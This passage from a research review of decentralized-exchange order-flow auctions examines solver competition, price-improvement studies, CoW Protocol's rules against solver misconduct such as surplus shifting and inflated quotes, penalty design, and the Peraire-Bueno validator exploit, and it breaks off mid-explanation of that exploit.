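| One public pool | 19,940 | +25 bp | Better routes often exist |
| Best route through many pools | 19,980 | +5 bp | It depends on the routing software |
| Midpoint between buy and sell offers on a large conventional exchange | 20,010 | −10 bp | Nobody can trade a large amount at it |

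A solver's quote is a poor benchmark for judging the price a user received. CoW Protocol's *CIP-72* reported that solvers, who then earned a fixed reward per quote, often quoted prices they did not intend to match. An inflated quote makes an honest trade look like a loss. Most researchers have therefore compared the user's price with that of a simulated trade the user could have made without a solver.

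### An early estimate of 4 to 5 basis points

*Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (Bachu, Wan and Moallemi, 2024) examines 16,044 swaps between ETH and USDC, worth $386 million, that users made on the Uniswap and 1inch websites in November and December 2023. Each website sends some orders to solvers, through UniswapX or 1inch Fusion, and the rest to public pools.

One study used Uniswap's public routing software to find the best path for each swap through Uniswap's pools, then simulated that trade at the end of the block in which the real one settled. After network fees, Uniswap's users got prices that were on average 4.6 bp better than the simulated ones, and 1inch's users got prices 4.3 bp better, or $4.60 and $4.30 on a $10,000 trade. Most of the gain came from solvers' access to more sources of tokens. Higher network costs offset between 0.5 and 1 bp.

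These averages include the swaps that never went to a solver. Uniswap's website uses UniswapX only when a solver's quote beats the pools, so the UniswapX orders alone would have included only those on which solvers expected to do well.

The simulation is biased when the real trade went through a Uniswap pool, because that trade had already moved the pool's price, which makes the simulated trade look worse. But the gain stayed positive at all eight block times that Bachu and colleagues tried, including the end of the previous block, before the real trade could have affected the price.

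A more serious limitation is that the averages weight each trade by its dollar value. For trades below about $25,000, the results were too noisy to show whether users gained anything. The average swap in the sample was worth about $24,000, and since a few large trades pull that average up, most users probably traded below that threshold. Bachu and colleagues also left out the fees the websites charge, so users may have kept less than 4 to 5 bp.

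Bachu and Wan worked for Uniswap Labs, and Moallemi, of Columbia University, advised the investment firm Paradigm and other financial technology companies. On its product page, Uniswap now cites research by Columbia and Uniswap Labs as evidence that UniswapX is "industry-best". The 2024 paper compared UniswapX only with 1inch, not with CoW.

### Three services against single pools

Yuminaga and colleagues also covered CoW trades, from August 2023 to February 2024. They compared solvers' prices with those in the largest single pools on Uniswap v2 and on v3, a newer version in which depositors can concentrate their money around the current price. Solvers' typical ETH–USDC trade got about the same price as in the v3 pool or a slightly worse one.

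This seems to conflict with the 4 to 5 bp from the same period, especially as a single pool should be easier to beat than the best route through many. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies summarize their trades. Yuminaga and colleagues report the median trade, so a $500 swap counts as much as a $500,000 one. If nine users trade $1,000 each and lose 10 bp, while a tenth trades $200,000 and gains 5 bp, the median result is a loss of 10 bp, but the value-weighted average is a gain of more than 4 bp.

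Their results by trade size fit this explanation. The table compares ETH–USDC trades with the v3 pool and lists each service's largest solvers between August 2023 and February 2025.

| Service | Small trades | Large trades | Largest solvers' share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoW Protocol | Very mixed | More than 20 bp better, in some cases almost 150 | 25% for the largest, about 10% each for the next five |
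| 1inch Fusion | Worse below 1 ETH | 5 to 10 bp better | 80% for the top three |
| UniswapX | Level or worse below 5 ETH | 0 to 10 bp better | More than 90% for the top two |

The service with the least concentrated solver market gave the best results on large trades, as one would expect if competition helps users. But three services are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. CoW's solvers routed more than 85 percent of their volume through public pools, while UniswapX's solvers filled more than 85 percent from market makers' own stock. CoW also gave solvers about 16 million of its own tokens a year, and 1inch gave them 10 million of its own, so the protocols paid for part of any advantage their users got.

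For the second pair of tokens, ETH and the memecoin PEPE, the measured improvement depended greatly on the benchmark. CoW's solvers beat the v3 pool by more than 500 bp on trades below 1 ETH, but their improvement over the v2 pool was minimal for most trades and grew only with trade size. The v3 pool held $2 million to $5 million, compared with $10 million in the v2 pool, so the 500 bp mostly reflects the worse price a user would have got by choosing the wrong pool.

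ETH–USDC trades on all three services did worse than the midpoint price on Binance, a large conventional exchange. The shortfall was about 5 to 10 basis points for trades near 100 ETH, but more than 1,000 basis points for the smallest trades, because a fixed network fee is a large part of a small order. A real order on Binance would also have done worse than the midpoint.

Yuminaga and colleagues could include only completed orders. If solvers filled the profitable orders and let others expire, the results make solvers look better than they are. The blockchain also doesn't record when a user submitted an order, so the study doesn't measure losses from waiting. One of its three authors worked for Flashbots and the others for Tenbin Labs and Semantic Layer.

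In a later comparison, CoW's own proposal *CIP-74* reported that CoW trades did more than 2 bp better than 1inch Fusion's in September 2025, relative to market prices. The proposal used this figure to argue that CoW could add a 2 bp fee and remain competitive.

### Why few solvers compete

Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets*, counted more than 2,000 addresses that had filled UniswapX orders since the service opened in 2023, but only 12 that did so in January 2024. The top three handled about 79 percent of volume. Uniswap Labs was restricting who could take part, so these numbers do not describe an open market. But Chitra and colleagues also show that a market can end up with few solvers even if anyone may enter.

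In their model, each of n potential solvers decides whether to pay an entry cost, for example for software and servers. Those who enter each find a price at random and then bid for the order. On average, the winner keeps the gap between the best price and the second-best, because it only has to beat its closest rival. An entrant that faces k rivals can therefore expect to earn

(average gap between the two best prices) / (k + 1)

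The size of the gap depends on how prices vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which very good prices are rare but have no upper limit, the average gap stays the same however many solvers enter, and an entrant's expected profit falls roughly as 1/k. If prices are spread evenly up to a maximum, the best prices get closer together as solvers enter, so the gap also shrinks and expected profit falls roughly as 1/k².

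Entry stops when the next solver's cost exceeds its expected profit. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the kth cheapest solver has a cost of about k/n. Setting this equal to the expected profit gives

- 1/k = k/n, so k = √n, for exponential prices
- 1/k² = k/n, so k = ∛n, for evenly spread prices

With 100 potential solvers, about 10 enter in the first case and 5 in the second. With 10,000, the numbers rise only to 100 and 22. Attracting more firms to the industry therefore adds relatively few bidders.

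Users can get much better prices when more solvers compete. If solvers' prices beat the public pools by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 20 basis points (bp), the user can expect to get the second-best price. That price beats the pools by an average of 13.3 bp with 5 solvers and 19.6 bp with all 100.

The result changes if prices vary so widely that one solver may have a far better price than all the others. Chitra and colleagues show that every solver may then enter, but the winner still only has to beat the runner-up. In their simulation of this case, when many solvers had entered, the user's price was only a small fraction of the best price available.

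The model covers a single order, but a real solver can spread its setup costs over thousands. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why entry slows than for predicting how many solvers a particular service will have.

### When fewer solvers can be better

Adding solvers can also make each one try less hard. Before bidding, a solver has to search for tokens and may need to buy some in advance. In a thin market, several solvers looking for the same scarce token push up its cost for one another. Each also has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to spend money on the search.

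Chitra and colleagues let each of k solvers choose an effort e at a cost of αe²/2, where α can rise with the number of solvers. Effort improves the price a solver is likely to find, and in equilibrium it satisfies

αe(1 + ek)² = 1

The table applies their formulas to the earlier range of 0 to 20 bp. α stays at 0.09 in one column and grows with the square of the number of solvers in the other (α = 0.01k²).

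| Solvers | User's expected gain if search costs stay the same | User's expected gain if solvers drive up each other's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 bp | 9.1 bp |
| 10 | 12.7 bp | 7.1 bp |
| 20 | 14.1 bp | 5.4 bp |

If α grows faster than the number of solvers, a planner who cares only about users may prefer a small group of solvers. Chitra and colleagues expect this problem mainly in illiquid tokens. They expect solvers to be most useful in liquid markets, where solvers interfere with one another less.

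Real services restrict entry. CoW Foundation, the legal body behind CoW, says in a 2026 filing that four of 15 keyholders must approve any change to the list of permitted solvers. But nobody has measured how quickly search costs rise with the number of solvers, so the model cannot show whether such a list is too short or too long. Little other theory is available. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), found only one formal analysis of intent systems.

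### What CoW's reward reform did to the market

*CIP-74*, which took effect on December 8, 2025, let researchers see how solvers respond to a change in pay. The old cap on a winner's reward was the same for every order, worth $24 at 2,000 USDC per ETH. The new cap depended on the protocol's fees, including the new 2 bp fee, which reaches $24 only on a $120,000 order. The change therefore tended to raise the maximum reward on orders above $120,000 and lower it on smaller ones.

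Zhang tracked solvers' shares of CoW's Ethereum volume for 395 days, from March 2025 to March 2026. He measured concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 when one firm has the whole market and 0.2 when five firms have equal shares.

After the reform, the concentration index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, equivalent to going from 5.7 equal-sized solvers to 4.1. The top solver's share rose from 29.6 to 39.5 percent. About 22 solvers were active both before and after, so the change came from business shifting between them, not from firms leaving. The sharpest break in the period came two to four days after the reform.

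But one company, Rizzolver, accounts for most of this increase. After adjusting for trends, Zhang estimates that the index jumped by 0.055 at the reform. Without Rizzolver, the jump is only 0.004, and the top solver's share falls by 2.2 percentage points instead of rising by 8.2 points. The overall figures could therefore reflect one firm's success more than a general effect of the new rules.

The pattern by order size is less dependent on Rizzolver.

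| Order value | Change in index | Change without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Business became more dispersed for small orders and more concentrated for large ones. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking like this would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Excluding Rizzolver leaves the ranking unchanged but removes more than half of the increase for the largest orders.

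Zhang attributes the concentration to the reform raising the reward on large orders, where solvers with large stocks of tokens have their greatest cost advantage. Changes in trading volume may also have contributed. Rizzolver's large trades fell from 191 a day to about 100 even as its share rose, so its rivals' business must have shrunk faster. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective* confirms that volume fell by more than expected after the new fee. Some of the concentration may therefore reflect which orders left CoW rather than who won the rest.

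UniswapX, whose rules had not changed, served as a comparison. Its index rose more, from 0.365 to 0.522, but the main break came on December 31, and a different firm was responsible. The timing only weakly supports a link between CoW's break and its reform. When Zhang tested other dates in the CoW data as if the reform had happened then, about 5 percent produced a jump in the index at least as large.

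A second event also tests the role of rewards, but the result is inconclusive. In February 2026, CoW cut its fee from 2 to 0.3 basis points for pairs of tokens with closely linked prices, which also lowered the cap on rewards. If Zhang is right, large orders in those pairs should have become less concentrated. The estimated change, −0.042, is in the predicted direction, but its margin of error includes zero.

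The market leader lost share despite high concentration. In 2025 Barter, then CoW's top solver with a 28.2 percent share, bought the code of its rival Copium Capital, and Barter's chief executive expected its share to pass 50 percent, according to Blockworks' *Barter buys rival solver codebase to expand CoW Swap dominance*. But Zhang found that Barter's average share fell by 19.3 percentage points after the reform, while Rizzolver gained 12.6 points and another solver, Kipseli, gained 11.7.

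### Did users pay more?

Zhang found no detectable change in the average price that CoW's users received. A simple comparison with UniswapX suggested that they did 25 bp worse, but it is unreliable because prices on the two services were already moving differently before the reform. A weighted combination of comparison data that tracked CoW more closely showed a gain of 2.8 bp, which could easily be chance.

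With 333,264 trades, Zhang's study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 7 basis points. It therefore rules out larger changes in the average, but not smaller ones that could still matter. Bachu and colleagues estimate the whole benefit of the solver-assisted websites at 4 to 5 basis points, so users could have lost all of a gain that size without Zhang's test detecting it.

*CIP-74 Retrospective* reports that CoW's fees rose from about 2 to 5.6 bp of volume with the reform. Even if users had borne the entire increase, it would have been too small for the test to detect reliably.

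An unchanged average could also hide gains for some users and losses for others. If large orders made up 80 percent of volume and their prices improved by 2 bp, prices for small orders could worsen by 8 bp without changing the value-weighted average. Zhang tested concentration by order size but reports only an average for prices.

### Small orders

Small orders are a particular concern. *CIP-85* warned that solvers might concentrate on large orders and specialise. In the 12 weeks it examined, around and after the reform, the solver that settled the most small trades earned only 3.3 ETH from them. It would have earned 25.3 ETH under the proposed consistency rewards.

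This also makes the fall in concentration among small orders hard to interpret. The index is based only on which solvers won, so it doesn't measure how many bid or how good their bids were. Users would benefit if concentration fell because more solvers competed for small orders, but it might have fallen because the strongest solvers no longer found those orders worth pursuing.

In the CoW forum thread *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, one solver complained that it was sometimes barely profitable while generating roughly seven to ten times as much revenue for CoW. A CoW team member replied that changing the cap again would still leave some useful services unpaid, such as being ready to fill an order if the winner fails. Zhang's data end before the consistency rewards could show any effect.

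Small orders attract less competition elsewhere too. On Mayan Swift, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, Augusto and colleagues found that fewer solvers bid for USDC transfers below $100 than for larger ones. They saw no such clear pattern on Across, another service of this type.

The best-supported benefit is therefore a modest price improvement on large trades, and the studies do not separate the effect of competition from other causes. A solver may beat a public pool's price because rivals force it to bid well, because it has tokens the pool lacks, or because a protocol subsidises it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to offer similar orders to different numbers of solvers and compare the prices, reporting small trades separately.

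## How have solvers exploited the orders they won?

CoW Protocol's settlement contract checks that the solver is on an approved list and that the user receives at least the limit price. Beyond that, honest execution depends on written rules. In 2022, marco, harisang and colleagues proposed in *CIP-11* that CoW DAO review completed settlements and punish solvers that broke a set of "social consensus" rules. CoW has since added to these rules, which now form an unusually detailed public list of ways to mistreat an order. The list includes both conduct that CoW's staff had seen and conduct they only feared.

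### What the rules forbid

Suppose ETH trades at 2,000 USDC on public exchanges. One user wants to sell 1 ETH for at least 1,900 USDC, and another wants to buy 1 for at most 2,100. A solver can match them at any price in between, and their combined surplus is always 200 USDC. If the solver chooses 1,900, the buyer gets the whole surplus, and the seller receives 100 USDC less than a public pool would have paid. That match scores the same as a fair one at 2,000. If the solver secretly owns the buyer's order, it has taken 100 USDC from the seller.

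CoW therefore requires solvers to match or beat a benchmark called EBBO, for "Ethereum best bid and offer". CoW Protocol defines it as the price available on a list of public exchanges, including Uniswap and Balancer, either directly or through one intermediate token from a short list. Because prices can move between the auction and the settlement, CoW Protocol's *EBBO violations* lets an accused solver propose a different moment in that window for the comparison. If the public price briefly dipped to 1,990 USDC, the solver can defend a payment of 1,990.

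*Surplus shifting* means giving one user the gains from another user's trade. Suppose two users in the same batch are buying USDC, the first with a limit of 19,800 and the second with a limit of 49,900. The solver's routes yield 20,000 for the first and 50,000 for the second, so their surpluses should be 200 and 100. If the solver pays them 19,850 and 50,150 instead, the surpluses are 50 and 250. The total is still 300 and both users get more than their limits, but the first has lost 150 USDC to the second.

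A solver could also inflate its score by trading with itself. For example, it could place an order to sell 1 ETH for at least 1,500 USDC, then fill it at 2,000 with its own money. This would add 500 USDC of "surplus" to its bid and cost it little more than fees. It could also create a worthless token and trade it with itself at an invented price. When CoW picked a single winner per auction, this trick could have let a bid that offered real users 15 USDC beat one that offered them 20. The current auction compares group bids order by order, which should block the trick. On Ethereum, the winner's reward is also capped, so a solver would lose money if it traded with itself just to collect that reward.

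Solvers may use the tokens held in the settlement contract, for example to cover a small shortfall. Suppose a solver takes 10,000 USDC from the contract and leaves behind a token with a quoted value of 10,000 USDC that would sell for only 2,000. The user receives the promised amount, but the protocol loses 8,000 USDC. When CoW settles accounts with solvers each week, it usually values each token at its average market price over about an hour, which can be far from what a large amount of a rarely traded token would fetch. The rules therefore allow deliberate trades against the contract only if the contract ends up with a token that CoW has marked as trusted.

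Users can also attach extra steps, called *hooks*, to an order. For example, a hook can deposit the purchased tokens in a lending service. If the deposit costs 4 USDC in network fees, a solver that skips it can offer the user 3 USDC more than an honest rival and keep 1 USDC. The user gets a better price but not the deposit. An older version of CoW Protocol's rules gave this as an example of malicious conduct for CoW DAO to judge. CoW now checks hooks automatically and can suspend a solver immediately for skipping one. The solver only has to attempt the step, so it isn't at fault if the lending service rejects the deposit.

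### Pennying and overbidding

In *pennying*, a solver pays a little of its own money to win an order. *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions*, a 2022 post on CoW's forum, gives an example in which a user sells 1 ETH for at least 1,500 USDC and a pool would pay 1,510. The solver promises 1,515 and covers the missing 5 USDC itself. It then collects a reward of about $10 in CoW's own token, for a profit of $5. In data from August 2022, several solvers typically took a small loss on a trade, which suggested that they pennied regularly.

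The user gains from this because the solver does deliver 1,515 USDC. Some forum participants therefore opposed a ban. CoW's staff objected that pennying diverted rewards meant to pay for better software, and that a rich solver could take losses until its rivals gave up.

One participant blamed the rewards instead. In 81 percent of about 1,000 recent batches with at least five competing solutions, the second-best solution was within $5 of the best. A solver could therefore often win a $10 reward by giving away a few dollars. The participant also warned that a ban on pennying could catch honest solvers. A solver that loses $1 on each of 99 trades and gains $99 on the hundredth breaks even, but its typical trade looks like pennying.

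CoW banned systematic pennying, and CoW DAO later replaced the fixed reward with one based on how much value the winner adds. Solvers could still *overbid*, which means bidding more than they can deliver on average. Suppose a solver finds a trade with $10 of surplus that succeeds nine times out of ten, and bids the full $10. If the runner-up bids $9.50, the solver gains $0.50 when it settles and pays a $9.50 penalty when it fails, so its average result is

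0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $9.50 = −$0.50

Overbidding appeared almost immediately. According to *Report on the first two weeks of CIP-20*, CoW would have paid solvers less in total if it had set much looser caps on these payments. This suggested that solvers were bidding too high, though poor risk management on large orders could also explain it. Overbidding still seemed common in February 2026, according to *How penalties affect bidding of solvers*.

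### A diversion that passed the official test

In March 2025, CoW's staff began investigating a solver that had repeatedly shifted surplus from users to a CoW AMM, a type of liquidity pool that trades in CoW's auctions alongside users. Their account, *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, examines one widely discussed trade in which a user sold ETH for cbBTC, a token pegged to bitcoin.

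| Result | cbBTC |
|---|---|
| Official benchmark (EBBO) | 25.97 |
| Amount the user received | 29.6442 |
| A good route through Uniswap | 29.67 |

The user received about 0.026 cbBTC less than Uniswap would have paid, a loss of 0.862 ETH, or about 9 basis points of the order. The trade still met the official benchmark, and would have met it even if the solver had withheld another 3.67 cbBTC, more than 12 percent of the order.

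The benchmark was so low because it considers only simple routes, and a large order can exhaust their pools. The better route went from ETH to WBTC, another bitcoin token, and then to cbBTC. WBTC is on CoW's current list of intermediate tokens, so the route looks permitted, but the staff describe it as more complex than the benchmark allows. Uniswap's software may have split the trade or added steps.

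The 0.862 ETH is a minimum estimate of what the user lost. The solver found a way to execute the batch that produced more than the Uniswap route and gave the extra value to the pool. The staff wrote that the pool gained far more than 0.862 ETH but gave no figure. It is also unclear how much of this gain the user should have received, since the solver may have needed both the order and the pool to produce it.

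The staff did not name the solver or explain why it favoured the pool. The solver might have had money in the pool, or it could have been indifferent. Canidio and Henneke (2024), who both work for CoW Protocol, point out in *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* that solvers in a batch auction earn the same however they divide the surplus.

CoW had a separate test for surplus shifting, but in some cases the result was unclear and someone had to review the trades by hand. The monitoring system raised alerts about the pool's trades, but the staff admitted that they had not examined them in time because they were busy with other work. They began on March 24, several days before the matter became public on X, and worked backwards from the most recent trades. In the first few cases they resolved, the solver repaid everything it had shifted.

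### How the new auction responded

CoW had been working on a new auction for months. In April 2025, Angelidakis and colleagues proposed the fairness filter described earlier and planned to introduce it on all chains around May 20. According to Canidio and Henneke, the switch to the new auction began that summer and was still under way in October.

Under the new rules, a rival could have bid 29.67 cbBTC on the user's order alone, which would have disqualified any group bid that gave the user only 29.6442. CoW no longer has to guess the best route in advance, because competing solvers search for it. CoW DAO acknowledged that the old benchmark had required a lot of manual work and relied on its own assumptions about routing.

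Angelidakis and colleagues replayed about 35,500 auctions from late February and early March 2025 under the new rules. Total surplus rose by 1.2 percent, and the share of orders executed at the first opportunity rose from 69 to 92 percent. The researchers expected the old benchmark to become almost obsolete. But the replay used bids that solvers had made under the old rules, so it could not show how solvers would adapt to the new ones.

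The filter protects a user only if somebody makes a good bid on that user's order alone. Canidio and Henneke model two solvers and find that, if the bids on single orders work like a second-price auction, both solvers may decline to make any. The filter then has nothing to compare the group bids with. If winners pay what they bid on single orders, every user does better than in separate auctions of the same kind, but users as a group receive less than in the old batch auction. CoW's capped rewards put its auction somewhere between these two cases. Auctions of this kind typically attract 10 to 25 solvers, which makes it less likely that none of them would bid on single orders.

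CoW has kept both the price benchmark and the ban on surplus shifting.

### Quotes that solvers did not honour

A solver can also mislead a user before the auction starts, by quoting a price it doesn't intend to match. CoW DAO's *CIP-27* changed how CoW paid for quotes in July 2023. It allowed only active solvers to quote, because outsiders might offer prices too good for anyone to deliver, but active solvers later gave similar quotes.

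CoW paid a flat reward to the solver with the winning quote if the order was later completed, even by a different solver. Suppose the best available price for 1 ETH is 1,995 USDC. One solver honestly quotes 1,995, and another quotes 2,000. The higher quote wins, and the user, allowing a tolerance of 0.5 percent, signs for at least 1,990. A third solver then fills the order at 1,995. The user receives 5 USDC less than expected, and the reward goes to the solver that gave the false quote instead of the honest one. The inflated quote also raises the minimum the user will accept, so the order is more likely to be delayed or to fail.

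In the discussion of CoW Protocol's *CIP-72*, a staff member reported that among the five solvers that supplied the most quotes, 68 percent of orders were completed below the quoted price. Some of this is bad luck, since a 2022 check found that the price moved against the solver in about a quarter of trades. But on Ethereum, one solver's quotes were too high about 70 percent of the time, which is too regular to look like chance. They were typically too high by around 1 basis point, or $1 on a $10,000 trade.

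The flat reward was especially large relative to trade size on Base, where it was worth about 50 cents and the median trade was about $15. Bots there traded the same tokens back and forth, and solvers could collect a reward for each trade.

Under the 2025 rule, CoW paid for a quote only if the same solver later bid at least as much for the order. The table shows how many quotes from June 2025 would have qualified.

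| Chain | Quotes paid under the old rule | Quotes that met the new condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 97,765 | 12,979 |
| Base | 163,928 | 18,130 |

The difference overstates dishonesty, because an honest solver will also bid less than its quote if the market falls. Solvers complained that they would lose rewards they had earned. One also pointed out that a dishonest solver could still quote slightly more than everyone else. The dishonest solver would no longer be paid, but it would still prevent the honest solver it displaced from being paid.

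Another participant suggested paying the solver whose quote came closest to the final price, which is how CoW Protocol's quote rewards currently work. This removes the advantage of a high quote but creates a smaller incentive to deliver less than the solver could. A solver that quoted 1,995 USDC and can deliver 1,996 may prefer to deliver 1,995 to make its quote look more accurate. The auction should limit this, since a rival could offer 1,996, and there is no evidence so far that solvers do it.

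### Did every measure invite abuse?

With both pennying and inflated quotes, CoW paid for something easy to count, and some solvers found a way to produce it cheaply. Solvers bought wins because each one earned a fixed payment, and they quoted prices they could not match because quotes were paid the same way. Surplus shifting is a less certain example. The auction measured only the total surplus, but the solver may have ignored how it was divided without trying to exploit the measure.

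CoW's staff also predicted abuses that may never have happened. *CIP-85* warned that solvers might submit bids they never meant to carry out if CoW paid them for the number of completed orders they had bid on. CoW adopted this measure anyway because it was simple, then replaced it with the current points system in June 2026. In *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, a team member noted that staff had not seen such fake bids under an earlier scheme that also rewarded participation. However, fake bids would be hard to detect because they leave no completed trade behind.

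### Little is known about other services

There appears to be no comparable public record of misconduct by individual solvers on UniswapX or 1inch Fusion. Their solvers may behave better, or fewer people may be looking for misconduct. CoW handled $11.2 billion on Ethereum in September 2025, compared with $1.8 billion for Fusion and $650 million for UniswapX, according to Canidio and Henneke. CoW also debates its rules on a public forum.

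Some conduct that CoW forbids would be hard to define as misconduct elsewhere. In a Dutch auction, a solver breaks no rule by waiting for a price that is worse for the user. *Proprietary AMMs and Ethereum* explains that market makers' quotes on UniswapX are somewhere between binding and non-binding, because the terms on how often they must fill orders are settled off-chain. An outsider cannot easily check whether a market maker kept to those terms.

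Evidence is also missing for transfers between blockchains. Augusto and colleagues simulated attacks that exhaust solvers' funds, not solvers shortchanging users. Academic research does not fill the gap. Canidio and Henneke knew of only three other papers on these auctions, the studies of solver numbers and prices discussed earlier.

### Are these cases rare?

CoW's operators maintain that serious cases are uncommon. In its proposal for enforcing the price benchmark, CoW DAO referred to "a few trades" that had gone badly for users even though the solver had respected their limits. After the 2025 episode, the staff wrote that solvers had consistently repaid seriously affected users, and that surplus shifting still happened occasionally but much less often than before. They added that most of the affected users would not have done better on Uniswap.

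The repayments are good evidence that CoW acts on the cases it confirms, but they don't show how many it misses. The staff's account gives no total for the trades they checked or the money solvers shifted. The official benchmark would not have caught the cbBTC trade, and the alerts that did flag such trades went unread for some time. CoW investigates breaches of the benchmark only if someone raises them within three months, and few users would know they had received too little.

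During the 2022 debate over the rules, some participants worried that solvers could "buy" unfairness if they only had to repay what they had taken, and one suggested charging them double. If CoW finds half of the cases and recovers exactly the amount taken in each, the solver still keeps what it took in the other half.

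## What happens to executors who are caught?

Suppose an executor gains g by mistreating an order. Let p be the probability that someone detects it, and P everything the executor then pays or loses, including any repayment. Cheating loses money on average only if

g < p × P

If the executor only has to repay what it took, P equals g and the condition cannot hold, because even an executor certain to be caught would break even. The table shows the gain below which cheating would lose money under each of four hypothetical penalties.

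| Cost to the executor if caught | 10% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount it took | None | None | None |
| Twice the amount it took | None | None | Any amount |
| The amount it took plus a $1,000 fine | $111 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| The amount it took plus $20,000 in lost future profit | $2,222 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

Repayment alone can deter an executor that gains less from cheating than the user loses. If a solver earns $200 from a bad route that costs the user $1,000, and must repay the $1,000 if caught, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent.

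### CoW asks for repayment first

*CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) proposed CoW's procedure for breaches of its price benchmark after a large order got a poor price and somebody back-ran it. CoW's staff monitor trades for breaches, and users or rival solvers can report them, but the staff only investigate trades that come to their attention within three months. They calculate the user's loss and ask the solver to refund it. The solver has 72 hours to pay or to challenge the calculation.

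If the solver pays, the case ends. If it refuses, the staff exclude it from the auctions and publish their calculation on CoW's forum. Three days later, CoW DAO votes on whether to take the refund out of the solver's bond. The solver can return immediately if it wins the vote, or once its bond is full again if it loses. The staff can also exclude a solver sooner if they reasonably fear more damage.

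Even when CoW DAO slashes a bond, it takes only the refund amount. A solver that pays on request also loses no business, which puts it in the first row of the table. Chris and colleagues set no minimum for a refund, because solvers could otherwise take amounts just below the minimum.

The refund can also be smaller than the user's loss, because the solver can point to a brief dip in the public price and have CoW use that as the benchmark.

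The three-month limit matters more when a solver cheats steadily. If the solver takes $10,000 a month for a year before anyone notices, this procedure covers only about $30,000 of the $120,000.

The 2024 proposal also let solvers that used CoW's own infrastructure and bond recover some of what they refunded. If a back-run of the badly priced order had produced an MEV Blocker rebate, the solver could claim it. A solver that refunded $1,000 and claimed a $900 rebate would pay only $100. Reimbursement is reasonable after an honest mistake, since the searcher got most of the money, but it gives the solver less reason to avoid the mistake.

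The bond may not belong to the solver. *CIP-22* (Anna, 2023) gives the standard deposit at the time as $500,000 in a dollar-based token plus 1.5 million of CoW's own tokens. CoW DAO had funded a shared bond to make it easier for new solvers to join. If a solver covered by that bond refuses to pay, CoW DAO bears the loss, and the solver loses only its place in the auctions.

### Two slashings after security failures

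CoW DAO voted to slash the shared bond in 2023 because of Barter and in 2024 because of another solver, GlueX. Outsiders had used a flaw in each solver's software to take fees held in CoW's settlement contract, and neither solver had cheated a user.

Barter joined the auctions on January 27, 2023, and soon gave one of its programs permission to move tokens out of the settlement contract. Anyone could give that program instructions. Barter noticed the danger and switched to a safer program, but forgot to cancel the old permission. On February 7, a hacker used that permission to take $166,183, about a week of CoW's fees.

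CoW's operators cancelled the permissions and excluded Barter the same day. Within hours, Barter sent 166,300 USDC to the shared bond. Anna found no malicious intent but called the failure grossly negligent. CoW DAO approved the slashing with 99.9 percent of the vote and left Barter free to rejoin. By 2025, Barter was CoW's largest solver.

GlueX made a similar mistake 21 months later. *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) reports that GlueX gave a faulty new program permission to move seven kinds of token. On November 7, 2024, bots took $76,783 in 67 transactions, most of it in the first five minutes. CoW's staff responded to the alert within a minute and contained the problem in 38 minutes. GlueX repaid everything the next day and later returned to the auctions.

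In both cases the solver had repaid the shared bond before the vote, so the slashing only moved money from the bond to CoW's accounts. The cases do not show what CoW DAO would do to a solver that had cheated deliberately and refused to pay.

Requiring a solver to repay only the loss makes more sense for accidents than for theft. Barter and GlueX gained nothing from the flaws, and a drained account is easy to notice. If a $5,000 security review would remove a 10 percent chance of a $76,783 loss, a solver that has to cover the loss saves about $2,700 on average by paying for the review. But a solver that quietly underpays users keeps the money whenever nobody notices, so having to repay only the loss when caught is a weaker deterrent.

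Repayment also doesn't compensate for the extra work and stress of dealing with the incident. Chris and Angelidakis suggested that future penalties might exceed the damage for this reason, but they asked for nothing more from GlueX because the incident was an accident and no rule provided for a larger penalty.

### Lido adds a fine

Lido pools its customers' ETH and assigns it to validators run by independent operators. Builders' payments to these validators belong to the pool, so an operator who diverts one to a private wallet steals from the customers. Lido's *Penalties* sets the penalty in the programme for community operators at the stolen amount plus a fixed fine.

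A committee reports the theft on the blockchain, which locks the money in the operator's bond. Lido's governance must then confirm the penalty in a separate motion within a set period, or the money unlocks automatically. The committee can withdraw its report if the operator challenges it successfully. After confirmation, Lido destroys the confiscated tokens, which makes all other customers' tokens worth slightly more. The operator also loses any special benefits it had earned.

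Theft of a builder's payment (third row of the table) should be easier to detect than theft on CoW, because the blockchain shows where the payment went and nobody has to simulate a trade that never happened. If the committee catches 99 percent of thefts and the fine is 0.1 ETH, stealing loses money on average for any payment below 9.9 ETH. A secret payment outside the blockchain would be much harder to find.

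However, Lido does not pursue an operator for more than its bond contains. If an operator with a 3 ETH bond diverts a 100 ETH payment and loses the bond, it can still gain 97 ETH, minus the future income it would have earned from Lido. An operator could therefore behave honestly for years and steal only when its validator happens to propose an exceptionally valuable block.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

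In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used an Ethereum validator to take about $25 million from sandwich bots. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) put the amount at about $20 million.

The brothers had set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. When the network chose one of these validators to propose a block, the brothers sent eight bait transactions that appeared to buy obscure tokens. The bots bought the same tokens first, as in any sandwich attack.

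A validator that gets a block through a relay normally cannot read it before committing to it. The validator signs a *header*, a short summary of the block, and the relay then releases the transactions. The brothers signed a header with two fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the transactions. Because the header was invalid, the network would not accept the relay's version of the block, which gave the brothers time to build their own.

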